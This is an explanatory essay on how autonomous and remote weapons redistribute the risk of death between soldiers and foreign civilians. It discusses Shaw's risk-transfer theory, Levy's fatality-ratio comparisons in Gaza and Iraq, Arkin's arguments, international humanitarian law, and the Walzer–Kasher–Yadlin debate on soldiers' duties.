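# How autonomy in weapons redistributes risk between combatants and civilians

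## What shifting risk in war means, and where autonomy comes in

Since the 1990s, armies with advanced weapons have fought from growing distances and lost few of their own soldiers. Critics of these wars argue that fighting this way has shifted danger onto civilians in the countries under attack. The usual term for this is risk transfer, which means choosing weapons or tactics that lower the danger to one's own soldiers and raise it for someone else, here mainly foreign civilians. The sociologist Martin Shaw built a theory of recent Western warfare on the idea. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, are the latest way to keep soldiers out of the enemy's reach. It is hard to tell from past wars whether they also shift more danger onto civilians, because few records separate the effects of autonomy from those of other factors.

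Risk here means the chance of being killed, and harm means the deaths that occur. A village under armed aircraft may live with a real risk for a year without a death, while one bomb on a crowded shelter can kill many people in a war that was fairly safe for the average civilian. Investigators can count deaths, with difficulty, but they have to infer risk.

Five groups share the risk in a war like this: one's own soldiers, enemy fighters, local allies (who often do the close fighting while a foreign air force bombs), one's own civilians (whom an enemy may attack at home if the soldiers are out of reach), and foreign civilians. Force protection, meaning measures that keep one's own soldiers safe, can push danger onto any of the other four groups, or onto none of them. Calling it a transfer requires showing that somebody's risk rose compared with what the army would otherwise have done, and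 the result depends heavily on what that alternative is. Bombing a city may be better or worse for its people than a ground assault, but it is almost certainly worse for them than no attack.

The fatality ratio, here the number of foreign civilians killed for each of the attacker's soldiers killed, needs careful handling because it rises when fewer of those soldiers die, even if civilian deaths stay the same. If one war kills 100 civilians and 10 of the attacker's soldiers, and the next kills 100 civilians and 1 soldier, the ratio rises from 10 to 100.

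### From guided bombs to autonomous weapons

The recent shift in risk began with crewed bombing using precision-guided weapons, which steer themselves to an aim point by, for example, following a laser spot or a satellite signal. A crew can release them from high up or far off, beyond much of the enemy's fire, and the army needs to send fewer infantry forward. Although the steering is automated, people still choose the aim point, and a bomb that lands exactly where the crew sent it kills whoever is there, even if the intelligence was wrong.

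Remotely piloted drones reduce the crew's exposure by taking them off the aircraft. An operator, a few kilometres away or on another continent, watches through a video link, chooses the target and fires. A person still makes every targeting decision at this step, a point people often blur when they argue about "killer robots". With nobody aboard to tire or be killed, the aircraft can stay overhead for hours, which gives the operator more time to check who is below and also more opportunities to shoot.

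AI targeting aids are programs that propose or rank targets, which people then approve for attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate hand-built decision trees. Current versions learn from data. They pick out vehicles and soldiers in live sensor feeds, sift phone calls and social media posts, and in some cases nominate targets. They remove hardly anyone from the battlefield, but they take over the search, selecting which few of the thousands of possible targets a person sees. That person still makes the final decision, but can approve a target with a click instead of judging it carefully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, lists over-reliance on the software's output among the main dangers in its *Frequently asked questions* on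 military AI.

An autonomous weapon also determines the particular target, time and place of a strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, after activation, sensors measure features such as heat, shape, movement or radar reflections. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a stored general description such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. The user does not choose which object will trigger a strike and probably will not know which one it will be. The operator can now leave the area. The pilot of a short-range drone has to stay within radio range, where the enemy can search for the source of the signal. A weapon that needs no signal does not need a pilot there, jamming the link no longer stops it, and one person can launch many.

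A grey area lies between the last two steps. Wood and colleagues discuss it as "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the final approach, for instance when a drone has lost contact with its operator. The ICRC does not count the weapon as autonomous if a person picked the target beforehand.

The steps are not quite in order of date, because the simplest autonomous weapons are far older than drones. A mine is autonomous under the ICRC's definition because it responds to weight or contact and nobody chooses the particular victim. Mines are also about the purest form of risk transfer, since the soldier who laid the mine has left and the danger falls on whoever walks there next. States set rules for automatic submarine mines in 1907, restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

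By contrast, according to the ICRC, armed forces use most other autonomous weapons now in service against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. The danger to civilians therefore depends at least as much on where a weapon is used and what it targets as on its autonomy, and the ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening the limits on both.

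### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States argued for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group working under a treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons adopted one by consensus, covering only lethal systems. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the definition as one or more weapons, working with other technical parts, that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without a human operator intervening. The US Defense Department's definition is similar and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that 128 states agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument over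 the next two years, though many had wanted a commitment to a binding ban.

Definitions differ most over how sophisticated the machine has to be. A British doctrine paper of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that the declaration shaped the definition. They make a similar complaint about a scholarly definition that requires the weapon to change its own internal states as it operates. No army could properly test such a weapon before fielding it, so accepting the definition nearly amounts to accepting a ban. Broader definitions include landmines and decades-old missile interceptors. People can therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons have existed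 for generations or do not exist yet because they define the term differently. A broad definition is more useful for studying who bears the risk, because what matters to people on the ground is whether a person chose the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

A harder question is how much human choice puts a weapon outside the definition. The chair of the expert group addressed this in a session transcribed by the United Nations. If the people planning an attack have identified a particular enemy formation, such as a specific column of tanks, they have determined the targets. If they have specified only a class of targets, such as any tank of a certain type in a valley, and the weapon finds the individual targets itself, the weapon is still autonomous.

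The chair also said that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood object that this test is far too broad, because an interceptor built only to hit missiles can kill people when its debris falls on a town. Sari worries instead about where the weapon ends. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same expert group, required a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser, and in a network where many sensors can feed many weapons it might cover equipment that isn't a weapon.

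AI targeting aids are close to this boundary. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that the group's draft wording did not cover them, and the ICRC also treats them separately. That seems right as long as a person approves each target. If the same software is connected directly to a launcher without that approval, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon.

### Counting civilian deaths

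The two main claims about all these weapons are easier to keep apart with a small piece of arithmetic:

**civilian deaths = number of attacks × share of attacks that kill civilians × deaths in each such attack**

Multiplying the last two terms gives the harm per attack, which is the average number of civilians killed per attack, including attacks that kill none. The figures below are invented.

| | Attacks | Share that kill civilians | Deaths in each of those | Civilian deaths |
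|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older weapon | 100 | 10% | 3 | 30 |
| New weapon, same number of attacks | 100 | 5% | 3 | 15 |
| New weapon, twice as many attacks | 200 | 5% | 3 | 30 |
| New weapon, three times as many | 300 | 5% | 3 | 45 |

The new weapon halves the harm per attack, from 0.3 deaths to 0.15. If the number of attacks doubles, total deaths return to their earlier level, and any further increase leaves civilians worse off than before. In general, a weapon that cuts harm per attack by some factor lowers the total only if attacks grow by less than that factor. A tenfold reduction leaves room for many more attacks, but a 20 per cent reduction is cancelled once attacks rise by a quarter.

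The precision claim, that better weapons spare civilians, concerns the last two terms. Better identification of targets should lower the share of attacks that kill civilians, and smaller warheads should reduce the number of deaths in those attacks. The threshold claim concerns the first term. The threshold for using force is how strong a reason a government needs before it attacks or goes to war. Casualty aversion, the reluctance of a public or government to accept deaths among its own soldiers, helps to keep this threshold high, so a weapon that puts no soldiers in danger may lower it. The UN General Assembly mentions both possibilities in resolution 80/57, a lower threshold for conflict and better protection for civilians "in certain circumstances". Both can be true at once, because drones could kill fewer civilians per strike and still be used in more strikes. Evidence for one claim therefore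 does not refute the other.

If a government attacks on weaker intelligence because its own side is safer, both the number of attacks and the share that kill civilians go up. But some of the extra attacks may replace something worse, such as an artillery barrage, and a fair comparison then includes the deaths the barrage would have caused.

Autonomous weapons make it unclear what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander releases twenty of them at once, and two strikes kill three civilians each. If that is twenty attacks, 10% of them killed civilians, with an average of 0.3 civilian deaths per attack. If it is one attack, the figures are 100% and six. In the ICRC's legal view, each occasion on which the weapon selects and strikes something is a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree, so anyone comparing autonomous weapons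 with older ones has to check which count a study used.

### The legal rules

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties may fight once a war is under way, has three rules that bear on these numbers. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from fighters and military objects, and to aim only at the military ones. It also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the expected military advantage, which the attacker must judge beforehand on the information reasonably available. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, including choosing among weapons, giving warnings where circumstances allow, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically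 possible in the circumstances, including military considerations, and lawyers dispute how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians.

Autonomy moves these judgements earlier. The operator of a remotely piloted drone can judge at the moment of firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge at activation, for every strike it might carry out over the whole area and time it is active. The ICRC considers this manageable when the target is military by nature, like a submarine with a recognisable sonar signature, but very hard when the target is military only temporarily. Soldiers and the families fleeing them both use ordinary utility trucks, and a bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by noon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by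 nature and banning those that target people. The draft then before the expert group had neither provision. The ICRC adds that the duty of precautions may oblige an attacker to use a different weapon if it would let a human stop the strike in time or let the attacker warn civilians first.

All three rules apply to each attack separately. They affect how often attacks kill civilians and how many die in each, but they do not limit the number of attacks. In the invented example, each of the 300 attacks could be lawful, even though together they would kill 45 civilians, compared with 30 killed by the older weapon. A separate body of law governs whether a state may go to war at all.

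## Why safer soldiers might mean more danger for civilians, or less

*Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (Shaw, 2004) argues that since Vietnam the main political danger for a Western government at war has been the sight of people dying on television. If its own soldiers hardly ever die, a government takes a much smaller political risk by fighting. So Western armies fly above the reach of enemy guns, fire from long range and keep their troops behind heavy armour, and the people under the bombs face more of the danger. Shaw had in mind the Gulf War of 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The theory therefore rests on crewed aircraft, cruise missiles and artillery, and applying it to autonomous weapons is an extrapolation.

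Among the five features Shaw identified in this way of fighting, the killing falls mainly on enemy fighters, whom bombers and long-range guns can hit from a distance. Local allies do as much of the ground fighting as possible, as the Northern Alliance did in Afghanistan and the Kurdish militias did in Iraq. Critics complained that relying on Afghan militias weakened the hunt for Osama bin Laden. Bombs also hit houses, convoys and shelters by mistake, in what Shaw calls small massacres. Most kill a handful of people, some have killed 50 to 100, and the worst, at a Baghdad shelter in 1991, killed around 400. Planners try to avoid these massacres but know that bombing from high altitude will cause some, which is why Shaw calls the transfer of risk to civilians "deliberate and systematic".

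Another feature is that governments manage the news, because pictures of dead civilians can reduce their support too. The last is that they tolerate indirect deaths, from hunger, disease or ruined water and power supplies, more easily, because responsibility is hard to establish. Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives tried to count such deaths in Afghanistan. He started from an estimate that 8,000 to 18,000 people had died of hunger, exposure, illness or injuries suffered while fleeing, and judged that the war was to blame for at least 40 per cent of the lowest figure, or 3,200 deaths.

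### Shaw's table

Shaw's estimates of the deaths in the four wars are rounded, and the question marks are his own.

| War | Western soldiers killed by the enemy | Local allied fighters killed | Enemy fighters killed | Civilians the enemy killed in the events that set off the war | Civilians Western forces killed directly | Indirect civilian deaths from Western action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
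| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | hundreds? | 20,000–56,000 | low thousands? | 3,500 | 60,000–111,000 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | hundreds? | 1,000 | 12,000 | 500 | few? |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | few? | thousands or tens of thousands? | 3,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 3,200 (to January 2002) |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | few? | 9,200 | none | 3,750–9,900 | thousands |

Only the first column is reliable, because Western governments publish lists of their dead, though Shaw rounded those figures down to leave out accidents. The figures for local allies are guesses. The number of civilians killed in Afghanistan could be off by a factor of ten. For Iraq, the lower civilian figure and the count of fighters come from Conetta (2003). *The Wages of War* gives a margin of error of about 15 per cent for civilians and 17.5 per cent for fighters. The higher civilian figure seems to come from Iraq Body Count, a running tally that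 Shaw consulted in January 2004, so it probably includes some months of occupation. The last column stops soon after each war and leaves out, for example, deaths from the later sanctions on Iraq.

Even allowing for errors this large, the West killed at least ten times as many civilians as it lost soldiers in every war. The ratio of civilians killed directly to Western soldiers killed is 14 for the Gulf War, between 27 and 71 for Iraq, and between 17 and 167 for Afghanistan. Kosovo has no ratio because the enemy killed no NATO soldiers.

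Shaw conceded to defenders of these wars that Western forces probably killed more fighters than civilians directly, and far fewer civilians than American forces killed in Korea, Vietnam or the world wars. He therefore thought the charge of "indiscriminate" killing out of place. In his view, risk had moved back from civilians towards fighters since the bombing of the mid-twentieth century. His table supports the claim that more fighters than civilians died directly in Kosovo and the Gulf War. The claim is less secure for Iraq, where the highest civilian estimate exceeds the number of fighters killed, and adding indirect deaths reverses the balance for the Gulf War.

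Compared with the carpet bombing of earlier decades, these wars made civilians safer. But Shaw claims that high-altitude bombing endangers civilians more than other available means would, military or non-military, and the table doesn't show how civilians would have fared under those other means. It shows that soldiers and civilians faced very unequal risks. Showing that the soldiers' safety caused the civilians' danger would require a comparison in which the soldiers' exposure changes and little else does.

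### Levy's comparisons within one war zone

The Israeli political scientist Yagil Levy looked for such comparisons. In *Whose Life Is Worth More?* (2019), he doubted that wars with different goals and terrain are comparable at all, and he thought Shaw treated casualty aversion as too fixed. In Levy's account, a government ranks the lives of its own soldiers, its own civilians and foreign civilians, and the ranking changes with how willing the public is to accept soldiers' deaths and how strongly it supports using force. If the public supports force but will not accept the deaths, the army fires more heavily, which puts foreign civilians at greater risk. If the public is only weakly willing to accept either, the army stays in its bases or the government stays out of the conflict, possibly leaving its own civilians at greater risk.

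To address the measurement problem, he compares successive campaigns in the same arena using three or four fatality ratios together, because any single ratio can change for reasons unrelated to risk transfer. He then checks whether the army's tactics changed in the direction the ratios suggest.

Gaza is the clearest example. In an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, Levy compared Israel's ground campaigns there in 2008–09 (Operation Cast Lead) and 2014 (Operation Protective Edge). He used the Israeli military's counts of the Palestinian dead, which are much lower than the UN's, to avoid a dispute over the figures. For Israeli deaths, he counted only soldiers killed in the ground operations.

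| | 2008–09 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli soldiers killed | 9 | 44 |
| Gazan civilians killed | 295 | 761 |
| Gazan fighters killed | 709 | 936 |
| Civilians per soldier | 33 | 17 |
| Fighters per soldier | 79 | 21 |
| Civilians per fighter | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Levy rejects the conclusion that Israel shifted less risk to civilians in 2014 than in 2008–09, although the number of civilians killed per soldier killed fell by about half. In 2008–09 the government wanted a long ceasefire and its troops mostly avoided close combat. In 2014 it sent them to destroy tunnels under crowded districts that Hamas fighters were defending, so more soldiers were bound to die. The number of civilians killed per fighter killed doubled. The tactics also support Levy's reading. Troops used explosives with wide-area effects in dense neighbourhoods and fired artillery very close to civilians to cover the rescue of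 soldiers. One soldier told Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, that in areas civilians had been told to leave, troops were to kill anyone they saw within about 200 metres.

The numbers support this inference less strongly than they appear to. Tunnels under crowded districts put more civilians near each fighter, so the change of mission that explains the soldiers' deaths could also explain part of the doubling. The civilian count seems to cover the whole 2014 operation, including ten days of air strikes before the ground troops went in. The inference must therefore rest mainly on the evidence about tactics, which does suggest that the soldiers' safety was a motive.

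The American-led coalition in Iraq attacked Fallujah twice in 2004. It broke off the April assault after three weeks, mainly because of criticism over civilian deaths. For the second, in November and December, commanders planned a slower operation under strict rules against firing on non-combatants except in self-defence. It still killed more civilians than the first and wrecked much of the city, because, according to Levy, the rules loosened as the fighting went on. *Fireside Friday, December 8, 2023* (2023), a post on the historian's blog ACOUP, gives an American figure of about 2,100 fighters killed in the second battle and a Red Cross estimate of 800 dead civilians. That is about 0.4 civilians per fighter, the same as in Gaza in 2008–09.

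The later American campaigns complicate the theory, because leaders decided to put their own soldiers back in danger when killing civilians was no longer protecting the troops and was threatening the mission. Felter and Shapiro (2017) discuss this thinking as "courageous restraint" in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*. In NATO's 2010 attack on the Afghan city of Marjah, one of the cases in Levy's *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, soldiers took on more of the risk again. The American troop surge in Iraq in 2007–08 began with the same intention, but Levy concludes that it ended up transferring risk to civilians.

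*Protecting Civilians or Soldiers* (2008) views the new American strategy more favorably, as a late correction after years in which civilian deaths had followed "predictably from policy choices". Levy's warning applies to this view, because commanders can change the formal rules without changing what troops do.

Much the same armies with much the same weapons distributed risk differently from one year to the next, which is evidence against the view that technology alone determines who dies. Ish-Shalom, reviewing Levy's book in Hebrew, praises the case studies but faults the book for classifying the patterns without a theory of why a country moves from one to another. Without such a theory, it is hard to predict how a new weapon will redistribute risk.

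### What a fatality ratio cannot show

Late in 2024 Levy published a new ratio of 68 Gazan civilians killed for every Israeli soldier in the war that began in October 2023, higher than in Gaza in 2014 or in Fallujah. The figure appears in *Levy's Anti-IDF Argument Shows a Loss of Moral Direction* (Ortal, 2024), a hostile reply by a retired Israeli brigadier general. Ortal objects that an army could lower its ratio by fighting carelessly and losing more of its own soldiers, which is arithmetically correct. Levy had also criticised Shaw's work for comparing different wars, as Levy does here with Gaza and Fallujah.

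Ortal then makes such a comparison himself, using the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016–17. He assumes that 30,000 civilians and 3,000 fighters died, or ten civilians per fighter. ACOUP puts the deaths at roughly 8,000 civilians and 10,000 fighters, or less than one civilian per fighter. Since the two ratios for a single battle differ more than tenfold, hardly any ranking of armies by this ratio is reliable.

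Better casualty counts would not show how careful an army was. An indiscriminate attack may happen to kill few civilians, as Opinio Juris' *Who Knew Al-Qassam Was the Most Moral Army in the World?* (2014) points out, and a careful attack can kill many. Most of Fallujah's people had fled before the second battle, which kept civilian deaths down regardless of how the troops behaved. Ratios of civilian to combatant deaths also depend on a chain of assumptions about who is a civilian. Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* describes how modellers often presume that women, children and the elderly are civilians and then infer the status of the men statistically.

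A ratio is also not enough to establish motive. Milburn (2026), in *Gaza and the Conduct of Urban War*, argues that dense terrain and human shields do not by themselves explain how many civilians die, and that campaigns differ in whose safety commanders put first. Orbach, Boxman and colleagues (2026) object to any comparison of Gaza with Fallujah, Mosul or the surge, arguing that those were different kinds of war. Levy's method of checking ratios against tactics is a sensible response to this dispute, but it needs detailed evidence about orders and firing practices, which armies seldom publish.

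The ratio of civilian deaths to the attacker's own military deaths is not useful for autonomous weapons. If machines do the fighting and none of the attacker's soldiers die, the ratio is infinite whether the machines kill one civilian or ten thousand. The measures that still work are civilians killed per enemy fighter killed, harm per attack and the number of attacks.

### A machine with no life to protect

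Shaw's and Levy's explanations both depend on soldiers having lives worth protecting. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked what happens when a robot takes the soldier's place. When a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, the driver may be a suicide bomber or may have missed the sign. A soldier who waits three more seconds to find out may die, so the soldier fires, and sometimes the car is carrying a family. A robot can wait, because if the car does hold a bomb, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier.

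In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin (2010) argues that autonomous weapons could one day kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, mainly because a machine does not have to defend itself when it is unsure what it is looking at, and a commander can sacrifice it. It could therefore move closer for a better look and hold its fire until someone shoots at it. In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he writes that such robots could "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant". If he is right, the motive for transferring risk to civilians disappears, because armies kept their distance to keep soldiers alive.

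Arkin also argues that machines may come to have better sensors than people and need not be built to feel anger or fear. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Violations were more common among those who had lost a member of their team. This suggests that keeping soldiers alive could protect civilians from revenge, the opposite of what one would expect from Shaw's theory.

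He expects success "not soon and not easily", in narrow situations within wars between states. He does not propose such weapons for counterinsurgency, the source of most of Levy's cases, and he supported a moratorium until the weapons could meet international standards. When he wrote, no one had solved the problem of recognising civilians or surrendering fighters, and his own software had run only in simulation.

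Even if machines can solve the recognition problem, Arkin's argument has a weak point, because a robot that can wait before firing won't necessarily be programmed to. He wants robots to obey the law better than soldiers do "without mission performance erosion", but waiting usually has a downside, such as the target escaping or the enemy destroying an expensive machine. Somebody has to decide how certain an identification must be before the weapon fires, and that person may care about the mission or the budget as much as a soldier cares about staying alive. Arkin also imagines robots working alongside soldiers. If the checkpoint guards a barracks, a robot that waits too long can get the people inside killed, so there is again a motive to fire early to protect soldiers.

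Remotely piloted drones offer a partial test of whether safer soldiers show more restraint, since their operators have nothing to fear from the people they watch. Arkin acknowledges documented abuses with these aircraft and worries that killing from a distance numbs the operator. He would reply that the operators are still human, with human failings. But fear for one's own life is not the only thing that makes people fire too soon.

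The same difficulty arises with one of Arkin's examples, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin blames the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which robots need not share. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* blames the way the crew and the ship's largely automated defence system worked together. Replacing the crew with software would remove the tendency Arkin describes, but it would also remove the people who might doubt the system.

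Better weapons can also change what commanders are willing to attack. Levy (2023), in *The Israeli army has dropped restraint in Gaza*, examined Israeli operations in Gaza that relied on air strikes alone and so put no ground troops at risk. Civilians made up about 40 per cent of the dead in 2012, 2021 and 2022, although Israel's munitions and intelligence had improved. Levy infers that greater accuracy encouraged Israel to strike targets in crowded areas that it would previously have avoided, and that precision brought "heightened boldness" instead of less harm. The civilian share is a rough guide, because it can stay level while the number killed in each strike falls, and the share did drop to about a third in May 2023. Although people chose these targets, Arkin's argument doesn't rule out commanders using a robot's extra accuracy in the same way.

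### Removing a brake on war

Arkin's argument applies once a war has started, and he lists a lower threshold for entering wars among the objections to it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) develops this objection more fully. It argues that because autonomous weapons replace soldiers, an aggressor faces fewer political consequences for attacking, and the harm from additional wars could outweigh any reduction in harm per war.

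Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, yet they think the danger grows as the weapons improve. A strong state could invade a weak one with little opposition at home. Unable to deter the invader by killing its soldiers, the weak state might turn to terrorism or assassination, which would put the stronger country's own civilians at risk. The group also expects well-matched rivals to have more small clashes, any of which could escalate.

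According to E-International Relations, the threshold for using force can also fall through how states interpret the law, even if voters pay no attention. On this account, once some states had drones, they came to treat targeted killing as acceptable and stretched legal concepts such as an "imminent" threat to justify it. Each strike made the next easier to defend.

Levy writes in his Good Authority article that sensitivity to soldiers' deaths makes armies aggressive but can also make them hold back. That helps explain why Arkin and the critics of autonomous weapons often fail to answer each other's arguments. A government afraid of losing soldiers may fire more heavily once it is fighting, but it may also decide not to fight. Weapons that put no soldiers at risk would weaken both effects, making the fighting less dangerous for civilians but exposing them to more wars.

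Money, allies and the fear of retaliation would still restrain the use of force. Criticism over dead civilians can restrain it too, and stopped the first attack on Fallujah. But if autonomous weapons spare civilians, as Arkin hopes, there will be fewer terrible pictures on the news and less pressure to stop fighting.

The threshold argument also counts against body armour and field hospitals, which reduce the number of soldiers killed, yet hardly anyone would abolish them to keep war unpopular. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield, which amounts to keeping soldiers in danger partly so that their deaths will restrain their government. A minister would probably struggle to defend this to a soldier's parents. Some of the wars that a lower threshold would allow might also be worth fighting. Shaw noted that stopping genocide was one source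 of the West's renewed willingness to use force. A lower threshold is bad for foreign civilians only if the additional wars do them more harm than good, which seems likely for most wars but is a separate claim.

### Observations that would tell the predictions apart

Shaw and Arkin disagree most directly about civilian harm per attack. A fair test would compare attacks by soldiers on the spot with attacks by machines, within the same army and arena and against similar targets. Shaw's theory predicts that harm rises as soldiers withdraw, while Arkin predicts that it falls, most of all where soldiers fire out of fear, as at checkpoints and in house searches. A drop in harm from planned strikes on fixed buildings would give Arkin little support, because fear doesn't drive those strikes.

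Records of how armies use the machines would also help. If commanders use the freedom to wait, the logs should show longer observation, more cancelled attacks and machines lost while holding their fire. Rules that let a robot shoot to save itself would be evidence against this, as would commanders lowering the certainty the weapon needs whenever they want more targets.

If the threshold argument is right, governments with weapons that are safer for their own soldiers will launch more attacks, including some in places or for reasons that would not have led them to attack before. Counting attacks is not enough to test this, since some of the new strikes replace older kinds of attack, and governments may buy drones because they already intend to use force. A better test compares similar disputes with and without the safer weapon available. Such cases are rare in history, so researchers try to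 construct them with survey experiments and war games.

In April 2004 the coalition called off its attack on Fallujah because of the civilians dying in it. If a government called off an attack by machines for the same reason, that would show that something other than deaths among its own soldiers could still restrain it.

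## How much danger soldiers owe foreign civilians

Whether armies do wrong by shifting danger onto foreign civilians depends on how much danger their soldiers should have accepted instead. The modern argument begins with the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revised a Catholic doctrine called double effect. Under the old doctrine, soldiers may attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, as long as they do not intend those deaths and the deaths are not out of proportion to the target's value. According to an editors' note in The New York Review of Books, Walzer's revision also requires soldiers to intend that the civilians survive and to take steps to spare them, even when those steps leave the soldiers worse off.

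In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, the philosopher McMahan (2010) quotes an example by Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit. Soldiers come under fire from the roof of a building. They could pull back and call for artillery, which might destroy the building and everyone in it. Walzer and Margalit want them to move close enough to find out who is inside or to aim directly at the men on the roof.

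Walzer asks soldiers to accept "some risk", but not so much that it endangers the mission, and he doesn't specify an amount. An officer has to ask whether another way of carrying out the mission would kill fewer civilians, and then whether the added danger to the troops is acceptable. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, says this is the best guidance philosophers can give from their offices.

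### The citizen in uniform

Two Israelis, the philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin, gave a different answer in a doctrine on fighting terrorism published in 2005 and 2006. It gives a state's own civilians the highest priority for protection, followed by foreign civilians in territory the state controls. The state's soldiers come next, ahead of foreign civilians in territory it does not control. Kasher and Yadlin classify Gaza as territory Israel does not control. Kasher advised the Israeli military's National Defense College, which Yadlin had commanded, and many Israelis believed the doctrine shaped the invasion of Gaza in 2008–09. McMahan thinks the planners probably took it into account, but he infers this from the posts the two men had held.

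Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, defend the ranking by asking how a state can justify to conscripts the risks it sends them to take. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and that the state needs overwhelming reasons to endanger a citizen's life. They count defending other citizens as such a reason, but not sparing a terrorist's neighbours if the army has already warned them to leave and does not control the area. They reject the label "zero risk" because ground combat is always dangerous. They distinguish the "justified" risk that the mission requires from the "excessive" risk of, for example, going in to separate fighters from the neighbours who stayed.

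McMahan objects that even if a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, it does not follow that it is more precious than a foreign civilian's. The ranking therefore rests on the state's special duty to people under its control. He answers this argument with an analogy. If his mother sent him on a dangerous errand and, because of her duty to protect him, told him to keep safe even if bystanders got hurt, he would have no more right to hurt them than an orphan on the same errand. In the same way, he argues, a state's duty to its soldiers cannot give them permission to kill foreigners. If the state cannot ask its own citizens to bear some burden of their defence, it certainly cannot impose that burden on other people.

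The analogy is a persuasive objection to the claim about state duties, but it leaves open how much risk a person must accept to avoid harming a bystander. Most people think that someone acting in self-defence may run a small risk of hurting a bystander to escape a large risk of death. McMahan tests only the strongest case for the soldiers, in which their war is just, and he thinks the doctrine plainly fails for soldiers fighting an unjust war.

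Margalit and Walzer also distinguish between rescuing people and not killing them. A state may risk its soldiers to save its own citizens, as Israel did in 1976 when it freed hostages at Entebbe in Uganda, without owing foreigners the same. But when soldiers endanger civilians by attacking, the civilians' nationality is irrelevant. To show this, they imagined Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizing an Israeli kibbutz, and asked whether Israeli troops could take less care if the civilians inside were foreigners. Kasher and Yadlin replied that the example was a straw man, because Israel has effective control of its own territory and would have to act as police do and accept no civilian deaths. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army with effective control would not need to attack.

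In 2016 Kasher and Yadlin refined the idea, defining effective control as established authority plus the ability to impose it, even through battle. This definition covers the kibbutz, but Israel can also impose its will through battle in much of Gaza. The remaining difference is legal authority, and it is hard to see why a child's claim not to be shelled should depend on that.

Kasher and Yadlin also deny that soldiers are safer than civilians. They argue that enemies aim at soldiers, who face mines and tunnels as well, while civilians can usually leave or take cover. Walzer replies that in wars from Korea to Gaza the dangers to civilians have been far greater. Death tolls don't quite settle this. Far more Gazan civilians than Israeli soldiers died in 2008–09, but Gaza had about 1.5 million people and Israel sent in only thousands of troops, so the average soldier may have run a higher risk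 than the average Gazan. But the dispute is about the people in a building that soldiers are about to shell, whose risk was far higher than the average Gazan's.

Warnings can reduce civilian deaths with less risk to soldiers. In the 2008–09 operation, Israel made more than 150,000 warning phone calls. Kasher and Yadlin count these as the "cost" that Walzer's rule requires, arguing that a cost need not put anyone in danger. Margalit and Walzer point to Vietnam, where American forces warned civilians to leave "free fire zones" and some stayed because they were old, sick, caring for relatives or had nowhere to go. An army that takes its duty seriously has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk.

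### Does a soldier's safety count as a military gain?

Kasher and Yadlin object that "some risk" is too vague to guide commanders. Different commanders would set different levels, although every soldier is entitled to a precise answer. They add that the rule defeats itself, because separating fighters from their neighbours gives away the soldiers' positions and the element of surprise. That endangers the mission, which Walzer says soldiers need not do.

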